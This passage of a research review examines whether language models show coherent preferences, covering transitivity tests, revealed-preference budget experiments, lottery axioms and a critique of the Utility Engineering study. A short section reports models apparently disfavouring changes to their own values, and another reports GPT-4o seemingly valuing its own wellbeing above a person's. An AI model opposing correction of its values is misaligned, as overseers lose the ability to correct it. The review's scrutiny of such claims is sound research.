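In a later study from the same research group, *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models which of two acts was morally worse, and analyzed each order of the two acts separately. Each act violated one of seven moral principles, such as fairness or loyalty, which gave 21 pairs of principles. Each model judged every pair at six levels of severity and in both orders, for 12 sets of 21 pairs per model and 60 sets across the five models. The researchers took the choice probabilities from the first token, with reasoning off.

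Weak stochastic transitivity held in 36 of the 60 sets. That is far above chance, since only 0.24% of the possible answer patterns for seven options fit a ranking. But only 8 sets, 6 of them from GPT-5.2, followed a single ranking with at least 90% probability on every pair. A mixture of rankings fitted 13 sets. These tests are pass-or-fail, so a set can fail by a tiny margin.

Swapping the order of the two acts changed the ranking, or the violations, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one set, Grok ranked physical harm worst in one order and second least bad in the other. Its ranking nearly reversed, which suggests that position decided many of the choices.

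When the researchers averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models satisfied both weak stochastic transitivity and the mixture condition. One was Gemini, which hadn't met the mixture condition in any single set. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the ranking from the averages matched none of the rankings from their individual sets. If every set meets the mixture condition, the average must meet it too, but the average can also meet it when individual sets don't. The pooling by Song and colleagues could have hidden failures in the same way.

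Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, are more favourable to mixtures. They asked seven open-weight models to compare 50 items in each of four tasks: which joke is funnier, which person a runaway car should sacrifice, which city is larger, and which isotope has the longer half-life. They then simulated how many violations of strong stochastic transitivity a single ranking with the same noise on every item would produce. The real models almost always produced more violations than the simulation, even when the researchers looked at one prompt and one order at a time. For instance, GPT-OSS 20B usually chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

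In most cases, a mixture of rankings predicted choices on unseen pairs at least as well as a single ranking. This doesn't contradict Wasson and colleagues, because a mixture can predict better than one ranking without fitting the choices exactly. The mixtures were also fitted to answers pooled over four prompts and both orders.

Mixtures probably don't explain all the violations. Gemma 4 31B had more violations than expected on the car dilemmas, yet the fit gave only one ranking. Noise that differs between items, as in the example above, could be the cause.

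A ranking in a mixture doesn't necessarily represent a set of values, since several models needed more than one ranking even for city populations, which is a factual question. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one, which looks like confusion about Denver.

### What gives a test power

**Options should be close in value.** If one option is clearly better, almost any model will choose it, so the choice provides little evidence about transitivity. As printed, one of the gamble sets used by Song and colleagues includes two gambles that each have a lower chance of winning and a smaller prize than another gamble in the set.

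**Close options need many repeats.** Suppose a model has a true cycle, choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A 60% of the time each. With 20 answers per pair, all three majorities match the cycle only 43% of the time. With 100 answers, they do so 92% of the time. But a model that is indifferent among the three options also produces majorities that form a cycle about a quarter of the time, however many answers the tester collects. So evidence of a real cycle requires all three choice shares to be reliably above 50%.

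**In a test for cycles, no single attribute should settle every choice.** A model that always takes the gamble with the higher chance of winning, or always the one with the larger prize, will never produce a cycle, even though it ignores the other attribute. Options that differ in several ways, with no common number to sort by, are a harder test. Testers can also improve one option step by step, which can expose cycles that randomly chosen triads miss.

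## Testing choices over budgets, prices and lotteries

A purchase gives the tester many comparisons, rather than the single one a pairwise choice gives, because someone who spends a budget on one bundle of goods has passed over every other bundle the money could buy. This section covers tests based on purchases, then tests based on lotteries and stated prices.

### Purchases that contradict each other

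Suppose apples cost $1 and bananas $2, and a subject with $12 buys 2 apples and 5 bananas. Later, apples cost $2 and bananas $1, and the subject spends $12 on 5 apples and 2 bananas. Each time, the subject could have bought the other bundle for $9 and spent the remaining $3 on more fruit. If more fruit is always better, the first purchase shows that the subject prefers the first bundle, and the second shows the opposite.

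The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out such contradictions. A subject that buys bundle x when it could afford bundle y reveals that it considers x at least as good as y. These comparisons can form chains, such as from x to y and from y to z. If a chain leads from x to z, GARP requires that the subject never buy z at prices where x costs less than z.

By Afriat's theorem, a finite set of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if some continuous, increasing and concave utility function ranks each purchased bundle at least as high as everything else the subject could afford. (Concave means that a mix of two bundles is worth at least the matching average of their utilities.) An equivalent condition is that there is a utility u for each purchase, and a positive number λ for the value of an extra dollar at the time, such that for any two purchases s and t

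uₛ − uₜ ≤ λₜ × (cost of bundle s at the prices of t − amount spent at t).

In the fruit example, this requires u₂ − u₁ ≤ −3λ₁ and u₁ − u₂ ≤ −3λ₂. Adding the two gives 0 ≤ −3(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible because both λs are positive.

Many utility functions fit purchases that satisfy GARP, so passing doesn't show which one the subject has. With only two goods, any cycle of three or more choices includes two that contradict each other. An experiment with two goods therefore can't find the cycles without such a pair that may appear with three or more goods.

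### Measuring the size of a violation

The critical cost efficiency index (CCEI) measures how far the tester must shrink the budgets to remove all violations. In the fruit example, the bundle not chosen costs 9/12 of the budget each time. If the tester counts only bundles costing less than 75% of the budget as affordable, neither purchase reveals a preference between the two bundles, so the CCEI is 0.75. A CCEI of 0.95 means that some utility function ranks each purchase above every bundle that was more than 5% cheaper.

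The Houtman–Maks index is the largest share of purchases that satisfy GARP together. Unlike the CCEI, it shows how many purchases are at fault. It is 50% in the fruit example, and would be 96% if one purchase out of 25 caused all the violations. The money pump index measures how much a trader could gain from the violations. In the fruit example, the trader buys each bundle when it costs $9 and sells it to the subject when it costs $12, gaining $6 on the subject's $24 of spending, or 25%.

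Andrews warns that the CCEI can equal 1 even when GARP fails. Suppose apples and bananas cost $1 each, and a subject buys 4 apples and 2 bananas for $6, although 2 apples and 4 bananas would have cost the same. The price of bananas then rises to $2, and the subject buys 2 apples and 4 bananas for $10, although the first bundle would have cost only $8. These choices violate GARP, but reducing the first budget by any amount, however small, removes the violation, so the CCEI is still 1. Andrews proves that drawing prices at random from a continuous range avoids the problem, provided the subject spends the whole budget and bases each choice only on current prices and income.

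A higher CCEI doesn't always mean steadier preferences either. *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index* (2021) describes two consumers whose tastes change by different amounts. When prices are random, the one whose tastes change more can get the higher score about three quarters of the time. The score also depends on the budgets, so it is only safe to compare subjects who faced the same budgets.

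### GPT-3.5 with 100 points to spend

Chen, Liu and colleagues ran the first such test on a language model in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023). In each of four tasks, GPT-3.5 divided 100 points between two goods at 25 random sets of prices. The pairs of goods were two risky assets; money now and money in a month; money for itself and money for a stranger; and meat and tomatoes. The researchers repeated each set of 25 decisions 100 times at temperature 0, and gave the same tasks to 347 people.

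The table shows average CCEI scores. Questions in the "reversed prices" column stated the same prices in the form "Y points = 1 unit" instead of "1 point = X units". In the last column, GPT-3.5 had to pick from 11 listed bundles.

| Goods | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5, reversed prices | GPT-3.5, 11 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky assets | 0.980 | 0.998 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
| Money now or later | 0.985 | 0.997 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
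| Money for self or stranger | 0.967 | 0.997 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Meat or tomatoes | 0.963 | 0.999 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

In the original format, between 81 and 95 of the 100 sets for each pair of goods had no violations. GPT-3.5 scored higher than people only in that format. Its scores fell in the other two formats, and people's scores fell by less.

Chen and colleagues suggest that in unfamiliar formats GPT-3.5 fell back on common phrases, such as "50-50 split" with reversed prices and "all or nothing" with listed options. But a model that always split its points equally, or always put them all into the same good, would never violate GARP, so the low scores mean that GPT-3.5 didn't follow any such rule consistently.

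### What random choices and simple rules would score

A test has little power if random choices would usually pass it. In the fruit example, a subject who picks a random point on each budget, with fractions of a fruit allowed, violates GARP only by buying fewer than 4 apples when apples are cheap and fewer than 4 bananas when bananas are cheap. Each of these has a probability of 1/3, so the subject violates GARP only 1/9 of the time. If one budget buys more than the other at every mix of goods, no choices can violate GARP.

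Adding budgets makes the test harder to pass, because each new pair of budgets is another chance for choices to contradict each other. When Chen and colleagues simulated random choices on their 25 budgets, 99.9% of the simulated subjects violated GARP. People often violate it too. According to *GARP-EFM* (2026), only 20 of the 154 people in an investment experiment with 50 budgets satisfied GARP.

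But adding more budgets cannot distinguish a considered preference from a simple rule. Spending half the points on each good maximises the product of the two amounts. Spending everything on the cheaper good maximises their sum, and buying equal amounts maximises the smaller amount. Each rule fits a utility function that never decreases as the amounts grow, and each scores 1 on any set of budgets.

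Chen and colleagues recognised this risk and checked whether GPT-3.5 bought less of a good when its relative price rose. The rank correlation between relative price and relative amount was between −0.95 and −0.99, compared with −0.67 to −0.83 for people. But this check can't rule out that GPT-3.5 split its points equally. Someone who always spends half the points on each good buys half as much of a good when its price doubles, so their correlation would be exactly −1.

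The fitted utility functions suggest that GPT-3.5 did something else, since it spent more on the cheaper good. For all four pairs of goods, the fitted function was close to the sum of the square roots of the two amounts. Someone with this function divides the points in proportion to the exchange rates. If a point buys 2 units of one good and 1 of the other, two thirds of the points go to the first. A model could get the same result by copying the ratio of the two numbers in the question, whether the question was about tomatoes or a stranger's income. The functions fitted to people's choices differed more between domains and gave much more weight to their own income than to a stranger's.

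### Later models on the same tasks

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, repeated the risk and stranger tasks with four newer models.

| Model | CCEI, risky assets | CCEI, self or stranger |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.994 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.980 | 0.994 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.953 | 0.968 |

Average scores in experiments on people range from 0.881 to 0.980 for risk and from 0.860 to 0.967 for sharing with a stranger. Asking the models to choose from 21 listed options lowered the scores of Llama and Qwen. Putting all 25 tasks in one prompt also lowered their scores, but not those of GPT-4o or DeepSeek.

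In the standard version, the model answered the 25 questions one after another in a conversation that included its earlier answers. In both versions, a model could therefore match new allocations to earlier ones. Asking each question in a separate request would prevent this.

The evidence on assigning roles to models conflicts. Wang and colleagues found that telling a model to act as a member of a profession or age group did not significantly change its score, and Chen and colleagues found the same for age, gender, education and ethnicity. But Andrews cites a 2025 study by Wen in which roles such as "biotechnology expert" substantially reduced compliance with GARP. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that such results vary with the prompt, the model, its version and the kind of good.

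It isn't clear how far a consistency score on point allocations applies to other decisions, even for people. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, scored 1,055 shoppers on the consistency of their investment choices and of two years of their supermarket purchases. The two scores were uncorrelated.

### Combining beliefs with preferences

A subject's choices can satisfy GARP even if no single set of beliefs explains them. To test for such beliefs, Andrews recommends a stricter test that the economists Federico Echenique and Kota Saito published in 2015. In this test, the subject buys tickets that each pay a dollar in one state of the world, such as rain.

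Suppose a ticket on rain costs $2 and one on dry weather costs $1, and the subject buys 5 rain tickets and 4 dry ones. Later both cost $1, and it buys 5 rain tickets and 8 dry ones. These purchases satisfy GARP, because the subject couldn't have afforded the second bundle at the first prices. But a buyer who doesn't like risk would buy more rain tickets than dry ones at twice the price only if it thought rain was at least twice as likely as dry weather. By the same reasoning, it would make the second purchase only if it thought dry weather was at least as likely as rain. If its beliefs haven't changed, no probability of rain explains both purchases by such a buyer.

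### Testing the four axioms on lotteries

*Sparks of Rationality* tests the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms directly, with questions that allow the answers "A", "B" and "Indifferent".

- **Completeness.** The tester asks for the same choice in both orders. Changing the answer with the order counts as a violation, and so does calling the options incomparable.
- **Transitivity.** The tester looks for cycles among three options, such as a lie that saves a life, a truth that leads to a death, and a silence that leads to a death.
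- **Continuity.** The model chooses between a sure $20 and a gamble on $30 or $10. The chance of $30 rises from 0% to 100% in steps of 5 points, and the choice should switch only once.
- **Independence.** The model chooses between two options, and then again after the tester mixes both with the same third option. The preference shouldn't change.

Reasoning improved compliance across model families and sizes. According to the study, models without reasoning often fail even basic requirements, and using them as economic agents is "fundamentally ungrounded". Prompting a model to act angry or afraid, or steering its internal activity towards an emotion, reduced compliance only modestly.

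Passing some of these tests is easier than satisfying the axioms they are named after. The prompts for the continuity and independence tests include an instruction to maximise monetary gain, so these tests measure how well the model pursues a goal it has been given. In the published independence example, one option gives a 67% chance of $30 and the other a 67% chance of $20, and both otherwise pay $10. The first is never worse, so choosing it takes no judgment about risk. The Allais problem requires such a judgment because one option is a sure payment and the other carries a risk of getting nothing.

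Andrews also points out that continuity can't be tested with a finite set of options. Whatever a model answers at probabilities 5 points apart, some probability in between could make it indifferent. Switching back and forth is still inconsistent, but because the model sometimes turns down a better chance of the larger prize, not because it violates continuity.

Reasoning may help models satisfy the four axioms by encouraging arithmetic, since always choosing the option with the higher average payout satisfies all of them. In a separate test without an instruction to maximise money, Qwen3-4B with reasoning switched from a sure amount to a gamble almost exactly where the gamble's average payout exceeded the sure amount.

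The written reasoning also raises doubts about whether the answers express preferences. When asked to choose between $20 and $30, Qwen3-4B went back and forth about what the user might be testing. It concluded that it should say "Indifferent" because it can't receive money, but then answered "B", the option of $30.

### Twelve models choosing investments

Buchanan and Foster score each axiom separately. They asked 12 models, with reasoning off, to choose between portfolios described by expected return and standard deviation. They averaged the log-odds from both orders to remove order bias, except when testing the effect of the letters.

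The table gives the range of scores from 0 to 1. For comparison, the last column shows the score of a hypothetical model that ignores the question and gives each option the same probability.

| Index | What it tests | Range | Ignoring the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The model answers with one of the offered letters | 0.758–1.000 | 1 |
| Reflexivity | Identical portfolios labelled A and B get equal probability | 0.000–0.836 | 1 |
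| Monotonicity | A portfolio with a higher return and lower risk gets more probability | 1.000 | 0 |
| Transitivity | If a beats b and b beats c, a beats c | 0.857–1.000 | Not scored |
| Continuity | Gradually improving a portfolio takes it through a tie with a fixed rival | 1.000 | Not scored |
| Irrelevant alternatives | Adding a third, worse portfolio leaves the odds between the first two unchanged | 0.122–0.920 | 1 |

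Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest transitivity score, and four models scored 1.000. If the third answer were random, the score would be 0.5. A perfect continuity score is less impressive, because the test begins with a portfolio the model ranks below the rival and ends with one the model ranks above the rival.

The reflexivity index is

1 − |P(A) − P(B)| / [P(A) + P(B)].

A model that assigns probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27 to two identical portfolios scores 0.54. Seven of the 12 models scored below 0.02, which means they put almost all the probability on one letter. This doesn't hurt the user when the portfolios are identical.

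The last index in the table measures the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which is a different rule from the independence axiom for lotteries. If D is the change in the log-odds between the first two portfolios after the tester adds a third, the score is

2 / (1 + e^|D|).

A score of 0.5 means that the odds changed by a factor of 3. Gemma 4 31B's score of 0.122 corresponds to a factor of about 15. The model can still prefer the same portfolio after such a change, for example if its odds fall from 100:1 to 7:1. Buchanan and Foster conclude that the models' rankings are fairly stable, but the strength of their preferences isn't.

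Being decisive also worsens a model's score on this index. Each extra percentage point of expected return, with the other term in the fitted utility function held fixed, raised the log-odds by 1.48 for Gemma 4 but only 0.04 for Llama 3.1 8B, which had the best score. Ranking the seven open-weight models from least to most responsive to returns gives almost the same order as ranking them from best to worst on this index. A model that hardly reacts to returns will probably hardly react to a third option either, so Llama's score of 0.920 is weak evidence of more orderly preferences.

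The fitted utility of a portfolio with expected return μ and standard deviation σ, both in percent, was

μ − β(σ² + μ²),

where a larger β means more aversion to risk. All 12 models were risk-averse, with β between about 0.003 and 0.011. Take one portfolio with a return of 8% and a standard deviation of 10%, and another with 12% and 30%. The fitted functions predict that Qwen 3 8B chooses the second and Ministral 3 8B the first. Buchanan and Foster also trained Llama 3.1 8B towards two chosen values of β, and its choices matched them closely. A model's attitude to risk may therefore be easy for a developer to change.

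### Stated prices that don't add up

A model can rank options without contradiction and still put inconsistent values on them. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested this by asking six models how many dollars another person would pay, based on a short description such as "Keeping the fare low is my main priority". The results therefore concern simulated preferences, not any preferences the models might have themselves.

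One kind of question asked for the most the user would pay for a flight, an apartment or a hotel room. The other gave two offers with prices and asked how much the second price would have to change to make the user indifferent between them. If the user values each item at some number of dollars and judges an offer by that value minus the price, the answers to the two kinds of question must agree.

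Suppose a model estimates that the user would pay up to $400 for flight X and $480 for flight Y, and both cost $350. Then Y's price could rise by $80 before the user was indifferent between the flights. If the model gives $50 when asked directly for this increase, its answers are inconsistent by $30. The closest consistent answers are $410 for X, $470 for Y and $60 for the increase, each $10 away from the model's original answer.

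Ford and colleagues did the same for all the questions about one user at once. They gave each item the dollar value that best fitted the average answers, then calculated the root mean squared error, an average that gives extra weight to large errors. This error is $10 in the example, so it can be much smaller than the conflict between two ways of asking. They sent each question to each model 15 times, each time in a separate request, for 27,000 answers in total.

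The table shows the remaining error as a percentage of the average price of the offers.

| Model | Flights | Apartments | Hotels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.6% | 1.6% | 19.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.1% | 2.0% | 18.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.0% | 2.2% | 19.2% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.0% | 3.2% | 23.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.9% | 6.1% | 36.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 5.0% | 2.8% | 44.9% |

The hotel figures don't show that models understand hotels less well than flights. For flights, the researchers fitted 19 values to 38 average answers, and a fit with that many values can easily hide contradictions in the answers. For hotels, they fitted only 3 values to 23 average answers. The hotel questions were also odd, since they included half-star rooms at $1,000 a night.

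Some of the error is random variation, which 15 answers are too few to average out. The researchers tested whether each model was more inconsistent than chance would explain for each of the nine user descriptions. Five models were inconsistent beyond chance on all nine, but Qwen was on only four, despite its large errors.

Most of the conflict was between the two kinds of question. The direct answer about two offers differed from the answer implied by the separate item prices by more than chance would explain in 42% to 88% of cases, depending on the model. In 2% to 12.5% of cases, the two answers clearly favoured opposite offers, so an assistant shopping for the user would choose differently depending on which question it had asked.

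Vague descriptions alone wouldn't explain the conflict, even if they led the model to answer for a different user each time. If every such user had consistent values, and both kinds of question produced the same mix of users, the average answers would still agree. The wording of the questions would also have to change which users the model answered for, or the values it gave them.

Framing also affects the prices people state. Ford and colleagues didn't ask people the same questions they asked the models, so the study doesn't show whether the models are less consistent than the users they stand in for.

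## Fitting a utility function to thousands of choices

Tests with budgets and lotteries cover only a few goods at a time. In *Utility Engineering* (February 2025), Mazeika and colleagues tried to summarise a model's choices among 500 outcomes, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid strike, with one utility function. They reported that such a function fits and that the fit improves as models become more capable, and they concluded that language models have value systems of their own. This conclusion is harder to support than the findings about fit, because a good fit describes a model's answers without explaining where they come from.

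### Collecting the choices

Each outcome is a short piece of text. Some describe something happening to "you", such as becoming a fry cook at McDonald's. Others describe a change in the world, such as a 10% fall in global poverty, or the treatment of AI systems, such as Japan granting some of them citizenship. The researchers made the model choose between two outcomes, presented each pair in both orders, and usually repeated each prompt ten times at temperature 1. They pooled the answers from both orders, so a model that always answered "A" counted as indifferent.

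The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, and asking about all of them in this way would take about 2.5 million answers. The researchers instead chose pairs in stages:

- They first compared each outcome with the same number of randomly chosen others and fitted a utility function to the answers.
- Among the pairs they hadn't yet used, they looked for outcomes that had similar fitted utilities and had appeared in few comparisons so far.
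- They asked the model about a batch of these pairs, refitted the function to all the answers, and repeated the process.

The method compares options with similar estimated utilities, much as some chess tournaments pair players with similar scores, because those comparisons are more informative. Asking whether a model prefers a kayak to an asteroid strike reveals almost nothing about where the kayak ranks among gifts, but asking whether it prefers a kayak to a horse helps place it. With the same number of questions, this method predicted choices more accurately than picking pairs at random.

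### The Thurstonian model

If a language model picks x over y in 80% of runs, a utility function with one fixed number for each outcome can't explain the other 20%. Mazeika and colleagues therefore used a Thurstonian model, which goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It treats the utility of each outcome as a random draw from a normal distribution, with mean μ and variance σ², and assumes that the language model picks whichever outcome gets the higher draw. If the draws are independent, the probability of choosing x over y is

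P(x over y) = Φ([μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)]),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

Suppose the means are one unit apart and both variances are 1. The gap divided by √2 is 0.71, and Φ(0.71) is 0.76, so the language model should pick the outcome with the higher mean 76% of the time. If the means were two units apart, it would do so 92% of the time. If they were one unit apart but both variances were 4, it would do so 64% of the time.

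A computer searches for the means and variances whose predicted choice rates best match the observed ones. Only relative values matter, because the predictions stay the same if you add the same amount to every mean or multiply all the means and standard deviations by the same positive number.

The order of these utilities is meaningful, and so are the sizes of the gaps between them. Von Neumann and Morgenstern measured gaps using choices between gambles, while fitting a Thurstonian model estimates them from how often choices vary. The two methods can disagree. Someone may take $101 over $100 every time, and $1,000,000 over $100 every time, so the choice rates are identical even though the extra money matters far more in the second case.

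### What a good fit shows

The researchers tested the fit by using the utilities to predict choices on pairs they had left out of the fitting. This matters because a function for 500 outcomes has 1,000 adjustable numbers, so it could match the fitted pairs partly by fitting noise in the choices. A prediction counts as correct if the language model more often picked the outcome with the higher mean. Accuracy rose steadily with model capability.

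The accuracy score is a reasonable test of whether a single ranking fits the choices. Each outcome has one mean, so the predicted majority choices cannot form a cycle. If the language model's usual choices form one, the function must get at least one of those pairs wrong.

A low score doesn't necessarily mean that the choices conflict. A language model that was exactly indifferent among all 500 outcomes would have coherent preferences. But chance would determine which outcome it picked more often in each pair, so no utility function could predict its choices much better than a coin toss. The score also ignores the strength of preferences, so a pair the model splits 51 to 49 counts as much as one it always decides the same way.

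A high score is easier to get when the outcomes differ greatly in value. A rough sense of good and bad is enough to rank half a million dollars above global devastation. The outcomes in the middle of the list, which include a kayak, a horse and a cloud storage account, are harder to rank. A single accuracy figure combines the easy pairs with the hard ones.

### What "scale" means in the results

The main text of *Utility Engineering* reports 18 open models and 5 proprietary ones, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but its appendix lists 28 open models. The paper's main result is that coherence emerges with scale. Its charts use a model's score on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam that Paleka and colleagues also used for comparison, as the measure of scale. That score measures capability rather than the number of parameters or the amount of training.

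MMLU questions and the preference questions both offer lettered options. A weak model that loses track of which letter goes with which option will do badly on MMLU and also give erratic preferences. Some of the rise in coherence could therefore come from models getting better at answering lettered questions.

Small models may also have much the same preferences as large ones but express them less reliably. In that case, the charts would show the measurement becoming less noisy as capability rises, rather than preferences emerging.

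### Decisiveness and completeness

More capable models chose the same outcome more consistently when the question was repeated and when the order of the options changed. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a sign that preferences are becoming more complete. But completeness allows indifference, so a model that doesn't care whether it gets a kayak or a horse can still have complete preferences.

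The interpretation also conflicts with the researchers' view that a model is indifferent if it always answers "A". If they are right, the less decisive models already had complete preferences, and the share of strict preferences grew with capability.

Forced choices alone couldn't have revealed preferential gaps. The test would also have needed to offer slightly improved versions of an outcome, such as the kayak plus a little money.

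Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that a model's choices might be decisive but arranged at random, so they also checked randomly chosen sets of three options for cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. The probability of a cycle fell below 1% in the largest models, although a model with a fixed ranking will produce fewer cycles just by being more decisive. Together with the accuracy on held-out pairs, this is good evidence that one ranking describes most answers from the more capable models.

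### Lotteries

To test whether the gaps between utilities are meaningful, the researchers added lotteries, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing, to the list of outcomes. They fitted a utility to each lottery as a whole and compared it with the average utility of its prizes, weighted by their probabilities. The two are equal if the model has the expected utility property.

For example, if $0 has a fitted utility of −1.0 and $100 has 0.2, a lottery with equal chances of each should have a utility of −0.4. If the utility fitted to the model's choices is −0.1, the error is 0.3. The average error was smaller for more capable models.

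The researchers found a similar trend for implicit lotteries, which describe an uncertain event without giving probabilities. In more capable models, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election was close to the average utility of the individual candidates winning. Across models, the correlation between MMLU score and the size of the error was −0.68.

The Thurstonian model treats a lottery as just another outcome, with its own mean and variance, so the fitting doesn't force a lottery's utility towards the average utility of its prizes. The fitted utilities are close to that average anyway, so the gaps inferred from how often choices vary roughly match the gaps implied by choices between gambles. This is some of the study's best evidence that the utilities measure how strongly the language model prefers one outcome to another, and not only the order of its preferences.

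Less capable models may do worse partly because their choices are noisier. Noise makes the fitted utilities less precise, which increases the average error even if the true utilities have the property. An average error can also hide a consistent departure from the property, such as the preference for a sure payment in the Allais problem. Testers could check for this by reporting the signed error separately for each kind of lottery.

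### Means and ends

An agent with goals values some things because they lead to others. To test for this, the researchers wrote 20 small scenarios, each with two starting states, two final states, and a probability of reaching each final state from each starting state.

Suppose that working hard leads to a promotion 70% of the time and coasting leads to one 20% of the time. If a promotion has a utility of 1 and no promotion has a utility of 0, someone who cares only about the promotion should value working hard at 0.7 and coasting at 0.2. Mazeika and colleagues looked for the rewards for the two outcomes that best reproduced a model's utilities for both actions and both outcomes, then measured the remaining error. The error fell substantially as models became more capable.

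The error stayed high when they substituted unrealistic probabilities, such as hard work making promotion less likely. This control shows that the method doesn't fit just any set of utilities. But it doesn't show that the model values hard work as a means to promotion. A model could give hard work and promotion similar utilities because it had learned that people approve of both, without connecting the two. A more direct test would be to tell the model that managers at a particular company promote people who put in little effort, and see whether its utility for hard work falls.

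### Looking inside the network

The researchers also used linear probes to look for the utilities inside the models. A linear probe multiplies each of a model's internal activations by a weight and adds up the results. The researchers gave the model the text of one outcome at a time and trained the probe to predict the mean and variance of that outcome's utility. In more capable models, utilities from the probe predicted choices almost as well as utilities fitted directly to the choices.

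So when a capable model reads about an outcome, its activations contain information about how it will rank that outcome. This is evidence against the idea that the order appears only when someone compares the answers. But a probe can find information that the network doesn't use to choose. It might also be detecting something that correlates with the ranking, such as how pleasant the text sounds.

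*Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026) follows Sripada in distinguishing a value scale that reflects choices from one that generates them. The theorems of decision theory concern only the first kind, since they apply regardless of what produces the choices. To get evidence that a scale generates choices, researchers have to change something inside the network and see whether the choices change.

Williams describes an experiment of this kind by Gilg and colleagues (2026), who found a direction in a model's activations that tracked its preferences between tasks. Pushing the activations along this direction could make Gemma 3 27B choose a task it would otherwise have rejected, but they found no such effect in the larger Qwen 3.5 122B. Removing the direction also left the model's ordinary choices almost unchanged, so Williams concludes that the direction is at most part of the mechanism.

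### Open-ended answers

Mazeika and colleagues also asked models questions without listing options, such as which one painting from the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum they would save from a fire. They then checked whether the answer was the painting with the highest fitted utility. The largest models gave the highest-utility answer more than 60% of the time, compared with 36.6% for Llama 3.1 8B.

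The researchers call this utility maximisation and describe the answers as decisions. The fitted utilities do predict answers in a format they weren't fitted to. But the answers don't affect any real painting, so the result mainly shows that two ways of asking about a preference give consistent answers. A model that named the most famous painting both times would also be consistent. A behavioural test is needed to show whether measured preferences guide what a model does in other tasks, and a 2026 replication included one.

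The meaning of 60% also depends on how many answers were possible. Random choice would match 20% of the time with five possible answers and 50% of the time with two.

### Exchange rates between lives

The most widely discussed findings came from particular values in the fitted functions. GPT-4o appeared willing to trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan, and about ten Christian lives for one atheist life. It also seemed to value its own wellbeing more than that of a middle-class American. Mazeika and colleagues note that the model may deny favouring one country's people if asked directly.

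To calculate these rates, they fitted a curve for each group,

U(N) = a ln N + b,

where N is the number of people. They then found the numbers at which two groups had equal utility. If both groups have the same a, the exchange rate between them is

e^(difference in b / a).

Because of the exponential, a modest preference can produce a large exchange rate. Suppose two groups differ in b by 0.5 and all the variances are 1. Given equal numbers of people, the model picks the favoured group 64% of the time. If a is 1, the exchange rate is about 1.6 lives to one. If a is 0.2, it is about 12 to one, although the choices at equal numbers are the same.

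A low value of a means the model hardly responds to the number of people. With a at 0.2, it would choose to save 1,000 people rather than 100 from the same group only 63% of the time. A rate of ten to one can therefore come from a strong bias between groups, a weak response to numbers, or both. The researchers excluded groups for which the curve fitted poorly, but a curve can fit well and still be nearly flat. Readers could tell these cases apart if the researchers published, with each rate, how often the model chose each group when the numbers were equal.

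Critics also questioned how the models interpreted the prompt, which asks which of two "observations about the state of the world" implies a better world. A reader could take this to mean which news is more welcome, rather than whom to save. News that doctors saved people in one country also reveals that those people were ill. So the rates don't establish that GPT-4o would recommend sacrificing ten Americans for one Japanese person if asked for advice in an emergency.

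### Attitudes to changed values

Another test measured corrigibility, meaning here the willingness to accept changes to one's values. The researchers took pairs of outcomes for which they knew a model's preference, and described a future in which the model had the opposite preference. They then measured how the utility the model assigned to that future varied with the original utility gap between the two outcomes. In more capable models, reversals of strong preferences tended to have lower utility than reversals of weak ones.

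Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as growing opposition to value change, though they add that it doesn't show current models actively resisting such change. A simpler explanation is that the models recognise some of the new preferences as dangerous. A model could object to a future AI that prefers an asteroid strike to a new sporting record, and so get a low corrigibility score, without being attached to its present values. Reversing strong but morally neutral preferences would be a better test of attachment.

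### Whose preferences are they?

Mazeika and colleagues argue that language models have developed value systems that their developers didn't intend. If a model were only repeating scattered opinions from its training data, they reason, its answers to thousands of separate questions wouldn't fit together so well. They also found that more capable models had more similar utilities, and suggest that this is because the models learned from overlapping text.

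Coherent answers are evidence that a model's opinions are not scattered, but the model may be answering from what it has learned about what people generally prefer, or about what an AI assistant should say it prefers. More capable models know more about both, so their answers would be more coherent and more alike, as the study found.

A language model can't paddle a kayak or live in a furnished apartment in New York, so the natural way for it to answer a question about being given either is to think about what a person would want.

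The study also shows that a model can produce utilities for someone else. The researchers told Llama 3.3 70B to answer as various American politicians and fitted a utility function to each set of answers. The functions for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, while those for Sanders and Donald Trump had a correlation of 0.13. These functions don't show that Llama itself holds the politicians' values, and it may similarly be playing a default character when it answers without such an instruction.

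Training can also change the utility function. In another experiment, Llama 3.3 70B played groups of six citizens with backgrounds drawn from US census data. Each group voted on a set of preference questions, and the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 10,000 of these questions. Its agreement with the majority vote on new questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. A developer can therefore shift a model's answers towards a chosen target, but the experiment doesn't show whether the training changed the model's values or only taught it which answers to give.

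The exchange rates are the best evidence against the simplest version of this rival explanation. No developer would train an assistant to rank lives by nationality, and the model may reject the ranking when asked. Still, training text can contain biases that few of its writers would endorse, and a model could learn those biases along with the writers' stated views.

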